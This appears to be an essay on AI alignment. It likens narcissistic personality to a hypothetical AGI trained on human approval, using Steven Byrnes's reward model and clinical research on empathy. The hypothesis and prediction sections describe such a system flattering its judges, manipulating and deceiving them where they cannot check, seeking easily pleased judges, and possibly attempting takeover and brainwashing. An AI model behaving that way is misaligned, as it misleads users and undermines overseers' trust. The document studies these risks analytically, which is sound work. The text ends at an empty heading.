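# Narcissistic Personality and Approval-Driven AGI: Seeking Admiration Without Concern for Others

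## Narcissism, two kinds of social reward, and the proposed analogy

Narcissism is a personality trait that combines self-importance, entitlement and a need for admiration. Everyone has some degree of it, and psychologists measure it across the general population. Psychiatrists also diagnose narcissistic personality disorder (NPD), a pervasive and impairing pattern of grandiosity, need for admiration and lack of empathy. People high in narcissism care a lot about what others think of them and tend to care less about others' wellbeing.

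The same combination could arise in a machine. Developers already train AI systems by rewarding them for results that people like. An artificial general intelligence (AGI, a hypothetical system with roughly the range of human abilities) might one day learn its social behaviour that way. If its reward depended on people's approval and not their welfare, it might come to treat them as a narcissistic person does, with flattery, manipulation and apparent kindness.

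### The trait and the diagnosis

Most research on narcissism concerns the grandiose form, which *Narcissistic admiration and rivalry* (Back, Kuefner and colleagues, 2013) calls characteristic of the trait in the general population. Vulnerable narcissism, in which a person is hypersensitive, withdrawn and prone to shame, matters more in clinical settings. A common questionnaire is the Narcissistic Personality Inventory. As *Gender differences in brain structure and resting-state functional connectivity* describes it, respondents choose one statement from each of 40 pairs, such as "I am much like everybody else" and "I am an extraordinary person", and score a point for each narcissistic choice. None of its seven subscales, which include authority and vanity, measures empathy directly, so a high score shows self-importance more clearly than indifference to other people.

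DSM-5 (the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders) requires at least five of nine criteria for the diagnosis, all listed in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* review *Narcissistic Personality Disorder*. Six concern grandiosity, fantasies of success, a belief in being special, entitlement, envy and arrogance. The other three bear most directly on the analogy: the person requires excessive admiration, exploits others, and is "unwilling to recognize or identify with the feelings and needs of others". This last criterion describes unwillingness, which is different from inability. Because only five criteria are required, two patients may have just one in common, and a patient can qualify without meeting either the admiration criterion or the empathy criterion.

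In the Merck Manual entry *Narcissistic Personality Disorder (NPD)*, Zimmerman gives a median prevalence of 1.6% across five epidemiological studies. He describes patients whose self-esteem is fragile because it depends on the regard of others. They watch to see what people think of them and may respond to criticism with rage, contempt or withdrawal.

Patients with NPD and people who score high on trait questionnaires are overlapping but distinct groups. *Validation of self-report measures of narcissism against a diagnostic interview* compared two questionnaires with a clinician's interview in 123 psychiatric outpatients in Switzerland. The correlations ranged from .299 to .498, so questionnaire and interview shared between 9% and 25% of their variance. Findings about high scorers therefore apply only partly to patients, and vice versa.

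DSM-5 also includes an alternative model of personality disorders. For NPD, it requires moderate or greater impairment in at least two of four areas (identity, self-direction, empathy and intimacy), plus the traits of grandiosity and attention seeking. The entry for self-direction includes "Goal setting based on gaining approval from others", and the entry for empathy describes a person "excessively attuned to reactions of others, but only if perceived as relevant to self". The empathy entry is close to a clinical version of the analogy because it combines close attention to other people's reactions with a lack of interest in anything beyond those reactions.

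Schalkwijk, Luyten and colleagues (2021), writing as psychodynamic therapists in *Narcissistic Personality Disorder*, find the phrase very apt. In their account, other people matter to the patient, even excessively, but as a means of maintaining self-esteem. One of their patients had a depressing weekend because she kept offering to help her friends and none of them needed her, whereas someone who wanted only what was good for the friends would have been glad they didn't need help.

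### Kinds of empathy

"Lack of empathy" is too coarse a description for what follows, because a person can have one part of empathy without another. Suppose a colleague loses her job. Cognitive empathy is knowing that she is frightened about the rent. Affective empathy is having a feeling of your own in response to hers, such as a sinking stomach. Empathic concern is the part of affective empathy that involves caring about her welfare, and it would move you to ask around for vacancies. A sinking stomach does not guarantee concern, since you could also relieve it by avoiding her.

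Clinical evidence suggests that NPD leaves cognitive empathy mostly intact. Schalkwijk and colleagues report that it is largely unaffected while affective empathy is significantly impaired, although their clinical impression had led them to expect a different split between grandiose and vulnerable patients. Jacobs (2022), in *The concept of Narcissistic Personality Disorder*, describes a reduced propensity for concern rather than a total absence of empathy. She adds that narcissistic people can appear compassionate when it serves them, which requires them to know what compassion looks like and when others expect it.

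### Reward functions and brain-like AGI

The machine half of the analogy comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AGI safety at the research organisation Astera. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to get higher rewards. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. A model-based program also learns how its world works and uses that knowledge to plan. Byrnes thinks the human brain learns this way, with a reward function that includes dozens of innate drives, such as those that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* summarises his picture of the brain as a learning subsystem, which learns from experience, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which supplies the reward signals. A brain-like AGI, which is still hypothetical, would learn the same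 way, except that programmers would write its reward function.

However, programmers would not write the machine's desires. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) distinguishes reward from desire. Reward is a signal inside the learner. When a hungry mouse eats cheese, the reward is the signal that eating triggers, not the cheese itself. A desire is a learned idea that was active just before a reward arrived and has come to seem good as an end in itself. It lasts only as long as it keeps predicting reward. Knowing a machine's reward function is therefore not enough to determine its eventual motives, and one has to argue for which desires a learner would form from it.

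### Approval Reward and Sympathy Reward

Byrnes groups human social rewards by whether the learner regards the other person as a friend or an enemy, and by whether that person is thinking about the learner. The rewards concerning enemies make their suffering pleasant and fights attractive, and he would leave these rewards out of an AGI. He considers including the two that concern friends, or anyone else who matters to the learner.

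Sympathy Reward fires when someone who matters to me feels good, whether or not they are thinking about me. Approval Reward fires when that person feels good while thinking about me. Bad feelings give negative reward in both cases. For a single other person, a simplified formula (not one that Byrnes uses) makes the relation clear:

social reward = (a × m + s) × v

Here v is how good the person seems to feel, and is negative when she seems to feel bad. The term m is 1 if she seems to be thinking about the learner and 0 if not. The weights a and s are the strengths of Approval Reward and Sympathy Reward. If s is zero, other people's feelings affect the learner's reward only when they seem to be thinking about the learner.

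Suppose a friend shows you the manuscript of her first novel, which is bad, and watches your face as you read. If you praise it, she beams at you, and you get Approval Reward. If you tell her that the plot stops making sense halfway through, she is hurt and you are the cause, so Approval Reward turns negative. In the short term, Sympathy Reward also pushes you towards praise, because praise makes her happy.

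The two rewards respond differently to what happens later. Six months on, thirty literary agents have turned the book down and she is miserable. Because she is thinking about the agents and not about you, her misery gives you no negative Approval Reward, but it does give you negative Sympathy Reward. You may feel that signal in advance, since in Byrnes's account imagining a friend's distress can trigger it. Sympathy Reward therefore gives you some reason to speak up today, or to send the draft quietly to a good editor and never mention it. Approval Reward gives you a strong reason not to speak up, and no reason to send the draft in secret.

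Sympathy Reward tracks how the writer seems to feel, which is not the same as concern for her welfare. *Social drives 1* acknowledges that this reward can lead someone to comfort a friend now and leave her worse off later. A sympathetic reader might also praise the manuscript to avoid seeing the writer disappointed. Her welfare depends on facts that neither reward measures directly, such as whether she learns to write a better book.

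Taking a longer view doesn't reliably make an approval-seeker honest either. If you expect your friend to thank you next year for frank criticism, wanting her approval gives you a reason to be frank. But you could earn the same gratitude by persuading her that the agents were fools and only you understood her talent. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes this problem for an AGI that ruthlessly pursued people's pleasure in its answers. If its goal were short-term pleasure, it would try to please and convince people rather than be correct. Byrnes expects worse from an AGI pursuing long-term pleasure, including attempts to take over the world and brainwash people.

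### The hypothesis

Suppose a capable learner has strong Approval Reward and almost no concern for others, and some things please the judge, the person whose approval it depends on, without benefiting her. The hypothesis is that the learner will flatter the judge, manipulate her when that works better, and appear kind throughout. Manipulation here means using deception or pressure to change what she believes or wants in order to gain her approval.

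In the proposed analogy with narcissism, strong Approval Reward corresponds to the need for admiration, weak Sympathy Reward to the reduced concern for others, and the learner's knowledge of people to the cognitive empathy that NPD leaves largely intact. This kind of machine differs from what Byrnes calls a "ruthless sociopath AI", which pursues its reward with callous indifference to people and norms. He suggests that human sociopaths feel both social rewards very weakly, whereas in the narcissistic case only Sympathy Reward is weak.

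The formula contains nothing about the entitlement, envy or arrogance found in narcissism, and a haughty person who demands praise does not much resemble a machine that gives it. Schalkwijk and colleagues narrow that gap by describing an "eager to please" narcissism, which they consider underdiagnosed, in which patients raise their own self-esteem by putting others in the spotlight. The difference in motive is harder to remove. Patients seek approval to steady their self-esteem, whereas the machine would seek it because a programmer had made it rewarding, which does not require a fragile self.

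Byrnes has made only parts of this argument. He lists sycophancy, sugar-coating, lying and jockeying for credit among the ways approval-seeking goes wrong. He has commented only briefly on NPD and called his ideas speculative. He guesses that patients have an unusually strong bodily arousal response to receiving someone's attention, which would strengthen all the effects of Approval Reward. This would explain the need for admiration more readily than the missing concern for others. In his model, both rewards arise from the same innate circuit, so an imbalance between them needs an explanation in people, even if an engineer could simply choose it for an AGI. He has also said that he was at a loss about narcissism and that there were few theories of its mechanism. The full analogy combines his reward model with clinical literature written to describe patients.

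He also sees benefits in Approval Reward, and credits it with much of human norm-following and honest pride. In *Notes on technical alignment*, he wants it as a check on Sympathy Reward, which alone might produce a machine that forced pleasure on everyone. In the comments on *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien*, he reports strong concerns that it would not provide that check in an AGI, but says he has no airtight proof.

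### What the hypothesis predicts

If the hypothesis is right, several things should follow:

- When the pleasing answer and the accurate answer differ, training on approval should make a system choose the pleasing one more often.
- The system should often know better. Its flattery should go with a good grasp of the facts and of the judge, as narcissistic charm goes with cognitive empathy.
- Early on, and wherever people can easily check the results, its behaviour should look like kindness. The difference should appear when they cannot check, or when helping would earn no credit.
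- With more ability and freedom to act, it should deceive its judges, seek out those who are easily pleased and discount those who are not.
- Adding concern for welfare should reduce all of this. Making approval more rewarding should not.

Byrnes's account of pride supports a rival prediction. After years of approval for honesty, people can come to value being honest for its own sake, and they may then stay honest when nobody is looking. An approval-trained system that reliably did the same would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. But Byrnes suspects that a machine would learn to seem honest sooner than it learned to be honest, because people's immediate reactions depend on how it comes across.

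The available experiments use language models, which are not brain-like AGI. Developers first train them to predict human text and then often apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a model towards answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. Byrnes argued in July 2026 that language models still get most of their power from imitation. A language model that flatters its users is therefore fairly direct evidence about training on approval, but weaker evidence about a machine that learned all its social behaviour from reward.

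## How narcissistic people pursue admiration

In the proposed analogy, Approval Reward corresponds to the narcissistic need for admiration. How well they match depends on what people high in narcissism want from others and how they respond when they get it.

### The loop

Morf and Rhodewalt (2001), in *Unraveling the Paradoxes of Narcissism*, describe narcissism as a process that keeps repeating. For example, a young surgeon high in narcissism might want his colleagues at dinner to see him as exceptional. He notices that the head of department is listening, so he tells the table how he rescued an operation that had gone wrong. His colleagues are impressed, his opinion of himself rises, and he expects the same from the next conversation. Then a colleague describes a harder operation of her own. He feels the loss at once and says she was lucky with her patient.

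This process happens partly between people and partly in the narcissistic person's mind. People high in narcissism take more credit for success than others do, and they overrate their own contribution to group discussions. They also revise their memories. When Rhodewalt and Eddings had participants experience a romantic rejection, the narcissistic ones afterwards recalled a more flattering romantic history than they had reported before. Those who embellished more had smaller drops in self-esteem.

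Morf and Rhodewalt also explain why the surgeon never has enough praise. The facts don't support his inflated self-image, so he needs other people to keep confirming it. But because he seeks out their praise and doesn't much respect them, he can't be sure what it is worth and soon needs more. His boasting also puts people off. He keeps boasting because it makes him feel better immediately, while the damage to his friendships comes later, and because most of the process is automatic.

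One experiment shows how a success can make the next failure worse. Rhodewalt and Morf gave people made-up results on two supposed IQ tests, one good and one bad. Narcissistic participants' self-esteem fell more than other participants' when failure followed success, and rose more when success followed failure. Those who had succeeded first were more likely to attribute the result to ability, which led to a bigger drop in self-esteem and more anger when they then failed.

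### Self-image or status

In *Process Model of Narcissistic Status Pursuit*, Grapsas and colleagues (2020) describe a similar loop, but with status as the goal. They define status as the prominence, respect and influence a person has in a group. Nearly everyone wants some status, but in their view, people high in narcissism want it more strongly, put it ahead of getting along with others, and pursue it even where doing so is out of place.

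Grapsas and colleagues' model has four steps. Narcissistic people first select situations that offer status, preferring public and hierarchical settings. They then watch for signs of their own and others' standing, such as who gets attention and whose advice the group follows. Next, they judge whether promoting themselves will work. If they think it will, they promote themselves, and if not, they try to lower someone else. Other people's reactions start the sequence again. The researchers suggest that changing an early step, such as which situations a person seeks out, may alter the behaviour more than changing a late one.

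The two models differ over the purpose of the loop. In Morf and Rhodewalt's model, the surgeon uses his colleagues to keep believing that he is exceptional. In the model by Grapsas and colleagues, he ultimately wants rank, and believing in his own superiority helps him get it by making him better at convincing others.

Behaviour in private should help show whether narcissistic people seek admiration to protect their self-image, as Morf and Rhodewalt propose, or to gain status. Rhodewalt, Tragakis and Finnerty studied self-handicapping, in which people create an obstacle before a test so that they can blame it if they fail. Narcissistic participants did this more than others, and the difference was larger when nobody else knew about the obstacle. This favours Morf and Rhodewalt's explanation, because a private excuse can protect a person's self-image without impressing anyone else. However,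 the confidence it preserves might still help someone gain status later.

The preference for hierarchies fits the status model better. People high in narcissism choose hierarchical settings over egalitarian ones if they can rise in them, whereas someone who only wanted to feel superior might avoid a contest they could lose. Neither finding is conclusive. *Narcissistic Self-Regulation and Norm Framing in Everyday Playground Encounters* (2026) also points out that much of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks that openly evaluate people. Such tasks make rank important to all participants, so they may exaggerate how much time narcissistic people spend pursuing it in ordinary life.

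### Admiration and rivalry

The surgeon's story and his remark about luck are different tactics, and Back and colleagues distinguish the same two sides of grandiose narcissism. They call the self-promoting side admiration. It includes fantasies of greatness, striving to be unique, and charm, and someone high in it would agree that being special gives them strength. They call the defensive side rivalry. It includes hostility, striving for supremacy, and running other people down, and someone high in it would agree that they want their rivals to fail.

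*The Bright, the Dark, and the Blue Face of Narcissism* associates the admiration side of narcissism with high self-esteem, gratitude, forgiveness and relatively little distrust. The rivalry side is associated with low agreeableness and lower self-esteem. Total scores on the Narcissistic Personality Inventory mix the two, so a modest positive correlation between narcissism and self-esteem can hide two opposite relationships.

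The same contrast appears within one person from moment to moment. *Translating trait to state assessment* measured people's momentary states with short lists of adjectives. When a person was in a more admiration-like state than usual, they also tended to have higher self-esteem and be more extraverted. In a more rivalrous state, they had lower self-esteem and were less agreeable.

Grapsas and colleagues treat admiration as the default and rivalry as what follows when self-promotion fails. They cite daily reports in which people who felt they had gained status showed more admiration, and people who felt they had lost it showed more rivalry. They also cite an analysis that sorted narcissistic people into two subgroups, one with moderate admiration and little rivalry and the other with moderate to high levels of both. No subgroup was high in rivalry alone, as one would expect if rivalry grows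 out of frustrated self-promotion. However, the daily reports can't show whether the loss of status or the rivalry came first, since a person who insults colleagues may lose status as a result.

A machine with strong Approval Reward would have an obvious reason to present itself well. It would have a reason to compete with others only if they could keep it from getting the judge's approval, as a second AI system seeking the same praise might.

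### Self-esteem from day to day

If self-esteem depends heavily on other people, it should follow their treatment of the person closely. Rhodewalt and colleagues tested this in a series of diary studies, which Morf and Rhodewalt review. High and low scorers on the inventory described each day's events and rated how they felt about themselves that day. A simplified equation shows what the researchers were looking for:

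self-esteem today = usual level + b × how well today's interactions went

If a person has a large b, their self-esteem depends strongly on how well others treat them that day. High scorers usually had high self-esteem, but it varied more from day to day and followed the quality of their interactions more closely, which implies a larger b. It also followed how much those interactions made them feel like themselves and how accepted they felt.

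The diaries can't establish the direction of cause, because a person who wakes up pleased with himself may also describe his conversations more warmly. The IQ experiment avoids this problem because the experimenters decided who succeeded and who failed. The sensitivity in the experiment was also fairly specific, since narcissistic participants reacted more strongly in self-esteem and anger but not across their emotions in general.

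### Status or liking

Wanting approval could mean wanting people to look up to you or wanting them to like you. *Winners, Losers, Insiders, and Outsiders* measures the two separately, by asking participants how much they feel that people "see me as an important person" (status) and "like me as a person" (inclusion).

*Desperately Seeking Status* found that grandiose narcissism had a strong independent association with wanting status and little or none with wanting inclusion. The same preference appeared when Morf asked people to get someone to like them in a conversation and gave them a choice of things to say. Morf and Rhodewalt report that narcissistic participants preferred to claim that others admired their sure judgement rather than admit that mistakes sometimes embarrassed them. Coders who listened to the recordings formed a worse impression of them than of the other participants.

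In a study by Morf, Ansara and Shia, boasting was risky because participants were about to meet someone who was likely to discover one of their weaknesses. Less narcissistic people were modest about the weakness, but highly narcissistic men went on inflating themselves. Morf and Rhodewalt call this orientation almost "pseudo-social" because the person needs an audience but has little interest in what it really thinks.

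Affection can even be unwelcome. Schalkwijk and colleagues quote a patient who told his therapist, "When you are so kind to me, I want to hit you!" They explain that the patient, who already needed help, found the kindness humiliating. It showed goodwill, but it also put the therapist above him.

The diaries count against the view that narcissistic people care only about status, because high scorers' self-esteem followed feelings of acceptance more closely than other people's did. Morf and Rhodewalt speculate that "acceptance" meant affirmation to these participants, but they had not tested this. The romantic rejection experiment also counts against that view, since people who did not care about being wanted would have no need to rewrite their past. The safest reading is that narcissistic people pursue status far more than being liked, and react unusually strongly to success and failure,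 but can still be hurt by rejection.

The analogy is limited here because nothing in Byrnes's definition of Approval Reward favours awe over affection. The surgeon boasts even when modesty would serve him better, whereas a machine would learn whatever behaviour its judges liked, such as being modest or giving compliments. Narcissism is therefore a better guide to how much such a machine would depend on its judges' reactions than to its manners.

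### Grandiose and vulnerable narcissism

The evidence so far has mostly concerned grandiose narcissism. Grandiose narcissists usually report high self-esteem and life satisfaction, and little depression or anxiety, while vulnerable narcissists think poorly of themselves and report more of both. Both groups want status. In *Desperately Seeking Status*, vulnerable narcissists also strongly wanted inclusion, but felt they had neither status nor inclusion.

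Jacobs reports that grandiose narcissists are especially sensitive to setbacks in achievement, and vulnerable narcissists to experiences of shame. A surgeon with vulnerable narcissism might want to tell the same story at dinner but keep quiet for fear that it would fail to impress anyone, then spend the evening resenting the colleague who did speak.

The grandiose and vulnerable forms of narcissism often occur together in patients. Jacobs describes patients as moving between the two, and suggests that which side shows depends partly on whether the person is extraverted or introverted. Schalkwijk and colleagues place patients on a continuum between the two and add that either side can be hidden. Someone may look arrogant to colleagues and feel worthless at home, or look timid and have private fantasies of triumph. A questionnaire filled in only once can easily miss the hidden side.

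### The inventory and the patients

Byrnes cites a finding that patients with narcissistic personality disorder score the same on the Narcissistic Personality Inventory as people without the disorder. He takes this to mean that the disorder has little to do with narcissism in the everyday sense.

The finding comes from Vater, Schröder-Abe and colleagues (2013), in *The Narcissistic Personality Inventory*, who gave the inventory to patients with NPD and to healthy controls. They also measured self-esteem with the Rosenberg scale, which asks people about their general sense of worth. The patients did not score higher on the inventory. The reason was their low self-esteem, which suppressed a difference that would otherwise have appeared. Suppression is easiest to see as a sum:

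difference between the groups = part due to the disorder + part due to self-esteem

The first part is positive because patients choose more of the narcissistic statements than other people with the same self-esteem. The second is negative because the patients had low self-esteem, and people with low self-esteem choose fewer of these statements. As a hypothetical example, if the disorder added four points and low self-esteem removed four, the two groups would score the same. Vater and colleagues conclude that the inventory is not a valid indicator of NPD unless researchers control for self-esteem.

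This supports a narrower conclusion than Byrnes draws. The disorder is associated with narcissistic answers, but something else about the patients hides the association in the plain score. The Swiss comparison of questionnaires with clinical interviews also found positive but modest correlations. Miller and colleagues (2014) compared a large set of narcissism questionnaires with experts' ratings of NPD, and the inventory was among the closest matches.

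These results can both be right. The experts were rating NPD as the diagnostic manual defines it, and most of that definition concerns grandiosity. Patients who reach a clinic may fit that definition and also be unhappy with themselves, since unhappiness is a common reason for seeking help. Pincus, Ansell and colleagues argue that older questionnaires cover too little and don't clearly separate normal from pathological narcissism. They designed the 52-item Pathological Narcissism Inventory to cover more of the disorder.

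Evidence about high scorers and evidence about patients therefore support different claims in the analogy. Most of the evidence about the loop comes from experiments that use the inventory, which show how confident, self-promoting people chase status. These experiments can't show that patients with NPD have the same confidence, and clinical descriptions of patients who feel inadequate are equally weak evidence that high scorers are secretly miserable.

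### Insecurity or appetite

There are two main explanations of why narcissistic people seek admiration. The older explanation is that narcissism is a defence against insecurity. On this view, children whose parents are cold, inconsistent or absorbed in admiring an imaginary version of them grow into adults with a fragile sense of worth, which they seek admiration to maintain. Jacobs describes the clinical version, in which fantasies of greatness compensate for underlying feelings of insufficiency.

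The other explanation is that the person simply has a strong appetite for esteem. Baumeister and Vohs (2001), in *Narcissism as Addiction to Esteem*, compare narcissism to an addiction, in which a person keeps giving in to an urge even though doing so is self-destructive. Grapsas and colleagues' account also fits this explanation, since it treats the desire for status as the dominant motive. So does Byrnes's guess that narcissistic people have an unusually strong bodily response to attention, which doesn't require a hidden sense of inferiority.

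People most often cite unstable self-esteem as evidence of insecurity, but it could also come from badly wanting status, since a person who does will feel every gain and loss. After a reminder of failure, narcissistic people also recognise words about worthlessness faster than others do. This could reflect a buried fear of being worthless, but Grapsas and colleagues interpret it as a sign that narcissistic people are monitoring their status.

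Researchers who have looked more directly for a fragile self in high scorers have mostly not found one. Morf and Rhodewalt favour the insecurity account, but report that their own group found no sign that narcissistic people know themselves less clearly or hold their self-views with less confidence. One study found that narcissistic people had simpler self-concepts, as the theory predicted, but five later attempts did not find this. Narcissistic people also don't explain away bad results more than others do, although a person defending a weak point might be expected to. Campbell, Brunell and Finkel (2006) add that narcissistic people feel good about themselves, are happy and function reasonably well.

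Research on childhood gives the insecurity account mixed support. Parents who see their child as more special and entitled than other children tend to have children who become more narcissistic over time, even after allowing for the parents' own narcissism. This looks more like teaching children to value status than emotional neglect. But parental coldness may also matter. Grapsas and colleagues describe parents who praise a child for gaining status and turn cold when the child loses it, which could produce both a strong desire for status and a fear of failing.

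For people who score high on grandiose narcissism, an appetite for admiration is a better supported explanation than insecurity. Insecurity fits people with vulnerable narcissism and many patients with NPD, whose low self-esteem has been measured rather than inferred from their boasting.

The choice also affects how we would expect admiration to change a person. If insecurity drives the loop, a person who came to feel secure should need less praise. An appetite for praise might grow instead. People's narcissistic self-views rise for a time when they gain status, and Grapsas and colleagues suggest that repeated gains may make the trait stronger. Approval Reward resembles an appetite in this respect, because more approval would always be rewarding unless programmers set a limit.

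## Whether concern for others is absent or only unused

The hypothesis requires a learner that wants admiration and has almost no concern for others. Narcissism is a good model of such a learner only if people high in narcissism care much less about others than most people do. On average they seem to care slightly less, and in some experiments a simple instruction removes most of the difference.

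### How large the deficit is

*Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) pooled 14 studies of 5,328 people, none of them patients. It compared the three Dark Triad traits: narcissism, Machiavellianism (a cynical, calculating readiness to deceive people) and psychopathy (callousness combined with impulsiveness). The table gives each trait's average correlation with affective and cognitive empathy, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one.

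The last column uses the affective correlation to estimate the percentage of people above the median on the trait who would fall below the median in affective empathy, assuming normally distributed scores. If the trait and affective empathy were unrelated, it would be 50%.

| Trait | Affective empathy | Cognitive empathy | High scorers with below-median affective empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | −.134 | .061 (not significant) | 54% |
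| Machiavellianism | −.291 | −.089 | 59% |
| Psychopathy | −.347 | −.229 | 61% |

A correlation of −.134 is small. Narcissism accounts for less than 2% of the variation between people in affective empathy, while psychopathy accounts for about 12%. Someone who scores above the median in narcissism has a 54% chance of scoring below the median in affective empathy.

The figure is also uncertain. It comes from the nine studies that measured both things, and their results differ. A study of 799 Italians found −.21, while one of 320 Australians found no relationship. Shukla and Upadhyay calculate that a further study could plausibly find anything from −.285 to .017. All the studies were surveys in which people described themselves on a single occasion. Affective empathy also includes catching another person's mood, so the figure is only a rough guide to empathic concern.

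Psychopathy is therefore a better human model of missing concern alone. Narcissism is worth studying here because it combines somewhat reduced concern with a strong need for admiration. In the formula for social reward, most people high in narcissism probably have a slightly below-average weight on Sympathy Reward, whereas the hypothetical machine's weight is close to zero.

### Rivalry rather than admiration

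The two sides of grandiose narcissism differ in a way the small average doesn't show. In *I don't feel ya*, Burgmer, Weiss and Ohmann (2021) asked 298 American adults to name a friend and imagine that friend passing or failing an exam, starting a romance, or losing a close relative. People high in rivalry, the hostile and defensive side, were less happy about the good news and less unhappy about the bad news. These correlations were about .3 in size, close to the figure for psychopathy. Admiration, the self-promoting side, did not correlate with people's feelings about a friend's good news.

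Even the most rivalrous participants felt bad rather than pleased when a friend failed, though less bad than other people did.

Burgmer and colleagues found a weaker version of the same result with a stranger. They showed 329 German students a photograph of Carla, a girl dying of a metabolic disease, and asked how they felt about her. Students higher in rivalry felt less compassion for her, while admiration was unrelated to compassion. The students then said whether a charity should give Carla special help at the expense of other sick children. Those who felt less for Carla were less inclined to put her first. A person can therefore feel little for one child and still make the choice that is fairer to all the children, which is one reason not to use affective empathy to measure how well someone serves other people's welfare.

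The split matters for the analogy because admiration is the side that resembles Approval Reward. If wanting to be admired made people care less about others, admiration should be associated with low empathy, but in these studies it isn't. Admiration and rivalry do tend to occur together, but the desire for approval does not seem to be what lowers concern for others. Indifference in a machine with strong Approval Reward would need another cause, such as a programmer never giving it any Sympathy Reward.

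### Patients

The meta-analysis excluded patients, who might show a larger deficit. In 2011 Ritter and colleagues used a questionnaire and laboratory tests to compare people with NPD, people with borderline personality disorder and healthy people. *Symptom severity and mindreading in narcissistic personality disorder* (Bilotta, Carcione and colleagues, 2018) summarises the results, reporting that the patients with NPD had low emotional empathy but normal cognitive empathy. *The dark side of empathy in narcissistic personality disorder* (Di Giacomo, Andreini and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 52 papers and reached a similar conclusion.

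Bilotta and colleagues' own study gives a less favourable picture of cognitive empathy. They asked outpatients at a clinic in Rome to describe a meaningful event from the past six months that involved another person. Interviewers then scored how well each patient could explain the event from that person's point of view. Patients with NPD scored 10.4 on average, compared with 11.7 for patients with a different personality disorder and 13.3 for patients with none.

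This doesn't necessarily contradict Ritter and colleagues. A patient may understand a character in a film and still misread his wife during an argument. Bilotta and colleagues give the example of two people who both see that Joe is angry. One works out what has upset him, and the other assumes that Joe is angry with him. The second has recognised the emotion correctly but related it to himself, much as the alternative model in DSM-5 describes.

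The researchers also looked at a larger group of patients at the clinic, whatever their diagnosis. Patients who met the lack-of-empathy or entitlement criterion for NPD did worse in the interview. Patients who required excessive admiration did not do worse once the researchers took the other criteria into account. This agrees with Burgmer and colleagues' finding that the desire for admiration and the failure of empathy are separate.

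Only 27 patients with NPD completed the study's interview, and every comparison group consisted of people seeking treatment. Still, the study suggests that the earlier description of cognitive empathy as mostly intact fits laboratory tests better than it fits patients' own relationships.

### What people report and what they can do

Much of this evidence relies on people describing themselves accurately. The patients with NPD in Rome reported about as little trouble identifying and describing their own feelings as patients with no personality disorder, but interviewers rated their understanding of mental states much lower. A questionnaire may also measure willingness rather than skill, since someone who disagrees with "I try to see my friends' side of things" might still be able to see it.

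*I understand your pain but I do not feel it* (Shahri, Zabihzadeh and colleagues, 2024) describes a meta-analysis that separates questionnaires from performance tests. On questionnaires, grandiose narcissism went with lower affective and cognitive empathy. On performance tests, it still went with lower affective empathy but had no clear relationship with cognitive empathy. This pattern would fit people who can work out what others feel but aren't inclined to. Shukla and Upadhyay, by contrast, found no reduction in self-reported cognitive empathy.

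Urbonaviciute, who studies narcissism and empathy at the University of Surrey, thinks understanding emotions without feeling them probably helps narcissistic people treat others callously.

Shahri and colleagues recruited 44 Iranian students who scored high on a short version of the Narcissistic Personality Inventory and 43 who scored low, from a pool of 611. The students watched six videos of people describing real experiences, three of physical pain, such as a torn knee ligament, and three of social pain, such as being ignored by a best friend. After each video, the students rated the speaker's feelings and their own. The speakers had already rated their own emotions, so the researchers could check how accurately the students judged them.

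High scorers judged the speakers' pain as accurately as low scorers did. They were slightly less accurate about specific emotions such as sadness and anger. The larger differences were in their own feelings, and mainly after the videos about social pain:

| Average concern for the speaker | Physical pain | Social pain |
|---|---|---|
| High narcissism | 4.77 | 4.68 |
| Low narcissism | 5.17 | 6.07 |

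Low scorers felt more concern for someone who was lonely or bereaved than for someone with an injury, while high scorers felt about the same for both. Shahri and colleagues suggest that social pain may be too close to fears that narcissistic people prefer to avoid, or that narcissistic people tend to see it as someone else's problem.

The groups came from opposite ends of the scale, about three standard deviations apart, so these differences are larger than they would be between two typical students. Two thirds of the high scorers were men and more than two thirds of the low scorers were women, although the researchers found no sign that this explained the result. They also acknowledge that their measures were essentially self-report, so a student who gave a low rating may have felt little, or may have felt more than they noticed or admitted.

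### Narcissism and psychopathy

Some writing on AI safety treats primary psychopathy, the emotionally detached side of the trait, as roughly equivalent to NPD. This has some clinical support, since descriptions of both include superficial charm, manipulation and a lack of empathy. Clinical studies of psychopathy have also often reported impaired affective empathy with intact cognitive empathy, as Ritter and colleagues found in NPD.

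In the general population, psychopathy accounts for more than six times as much of the variation in affective empathy as narcissism does, and only psychopathy is associated with lower cognitive empathy. These findings come from total scores on trait questionnaires, which don't isolate primary psychopathy and don't apply directly to patients, so they can't prove that the clinical conditions are distinct. But they make it unsafe to assume that a finding about one applies to the other.

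Narcissists also differ from sociopaths in their need for admiration, which may be the most important difference for a designer. A machine like Byrnes's sociopaths, with little Approval Reward, would ignore its judge's displeasure unless it had practical consequences. A narcissistic machine would be highly sensitive to displeasure and work hard to avoid it, which could make it seem much better behaved. A designer who treated narcissism and sociopathy as the same would not know which behavior to expect.

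### Three explanations for low concern

Suppose the surgeon from the dinner table meets a colleague who has just lost a patient and is close to tears. He says something brief and walks on. There are at least three possible explanations:

- **No weight.** He sees that she is upset, but her feelings don't matter to him.
- **No attention.** He would care, but he is thinking about his own presentation and her distress never really registers.
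- **Outweighed.** He feels sorry for her, but they are competing for the same post and he doesn't want to help a rival or show weakness in front of her.

A simple formula separates them:

concern he feels = s × k × her distress

As before, s is the weight he gives to other people's feelings. The new term, k, is how much of her distress he takes in, from 0 for none to 1 for all. He helps if the concern he feels is greater than the burden of helping. He might not help because her feelings have no weight for him (s is close to zero), because his attention is elsewhere (k is close to zero), or because the burden is high enough to outweigh his concern even though s and k are normal.

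Suppose someone asks him to imagine what she is going through, which raises k. If her feelings have no weight for him, he will understand her better but feel nothing more, though he might still help if someone he wanted to impress was watching. If he just wasn't paying attention to her feelings, he will feel more and be more likely to help. If his concern was outweighed, he already felt for her, so the request should change little. He would become more helpful if he had less to lose by helping, for example if she withdrew from the competition.

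### The perspective-taking experiments

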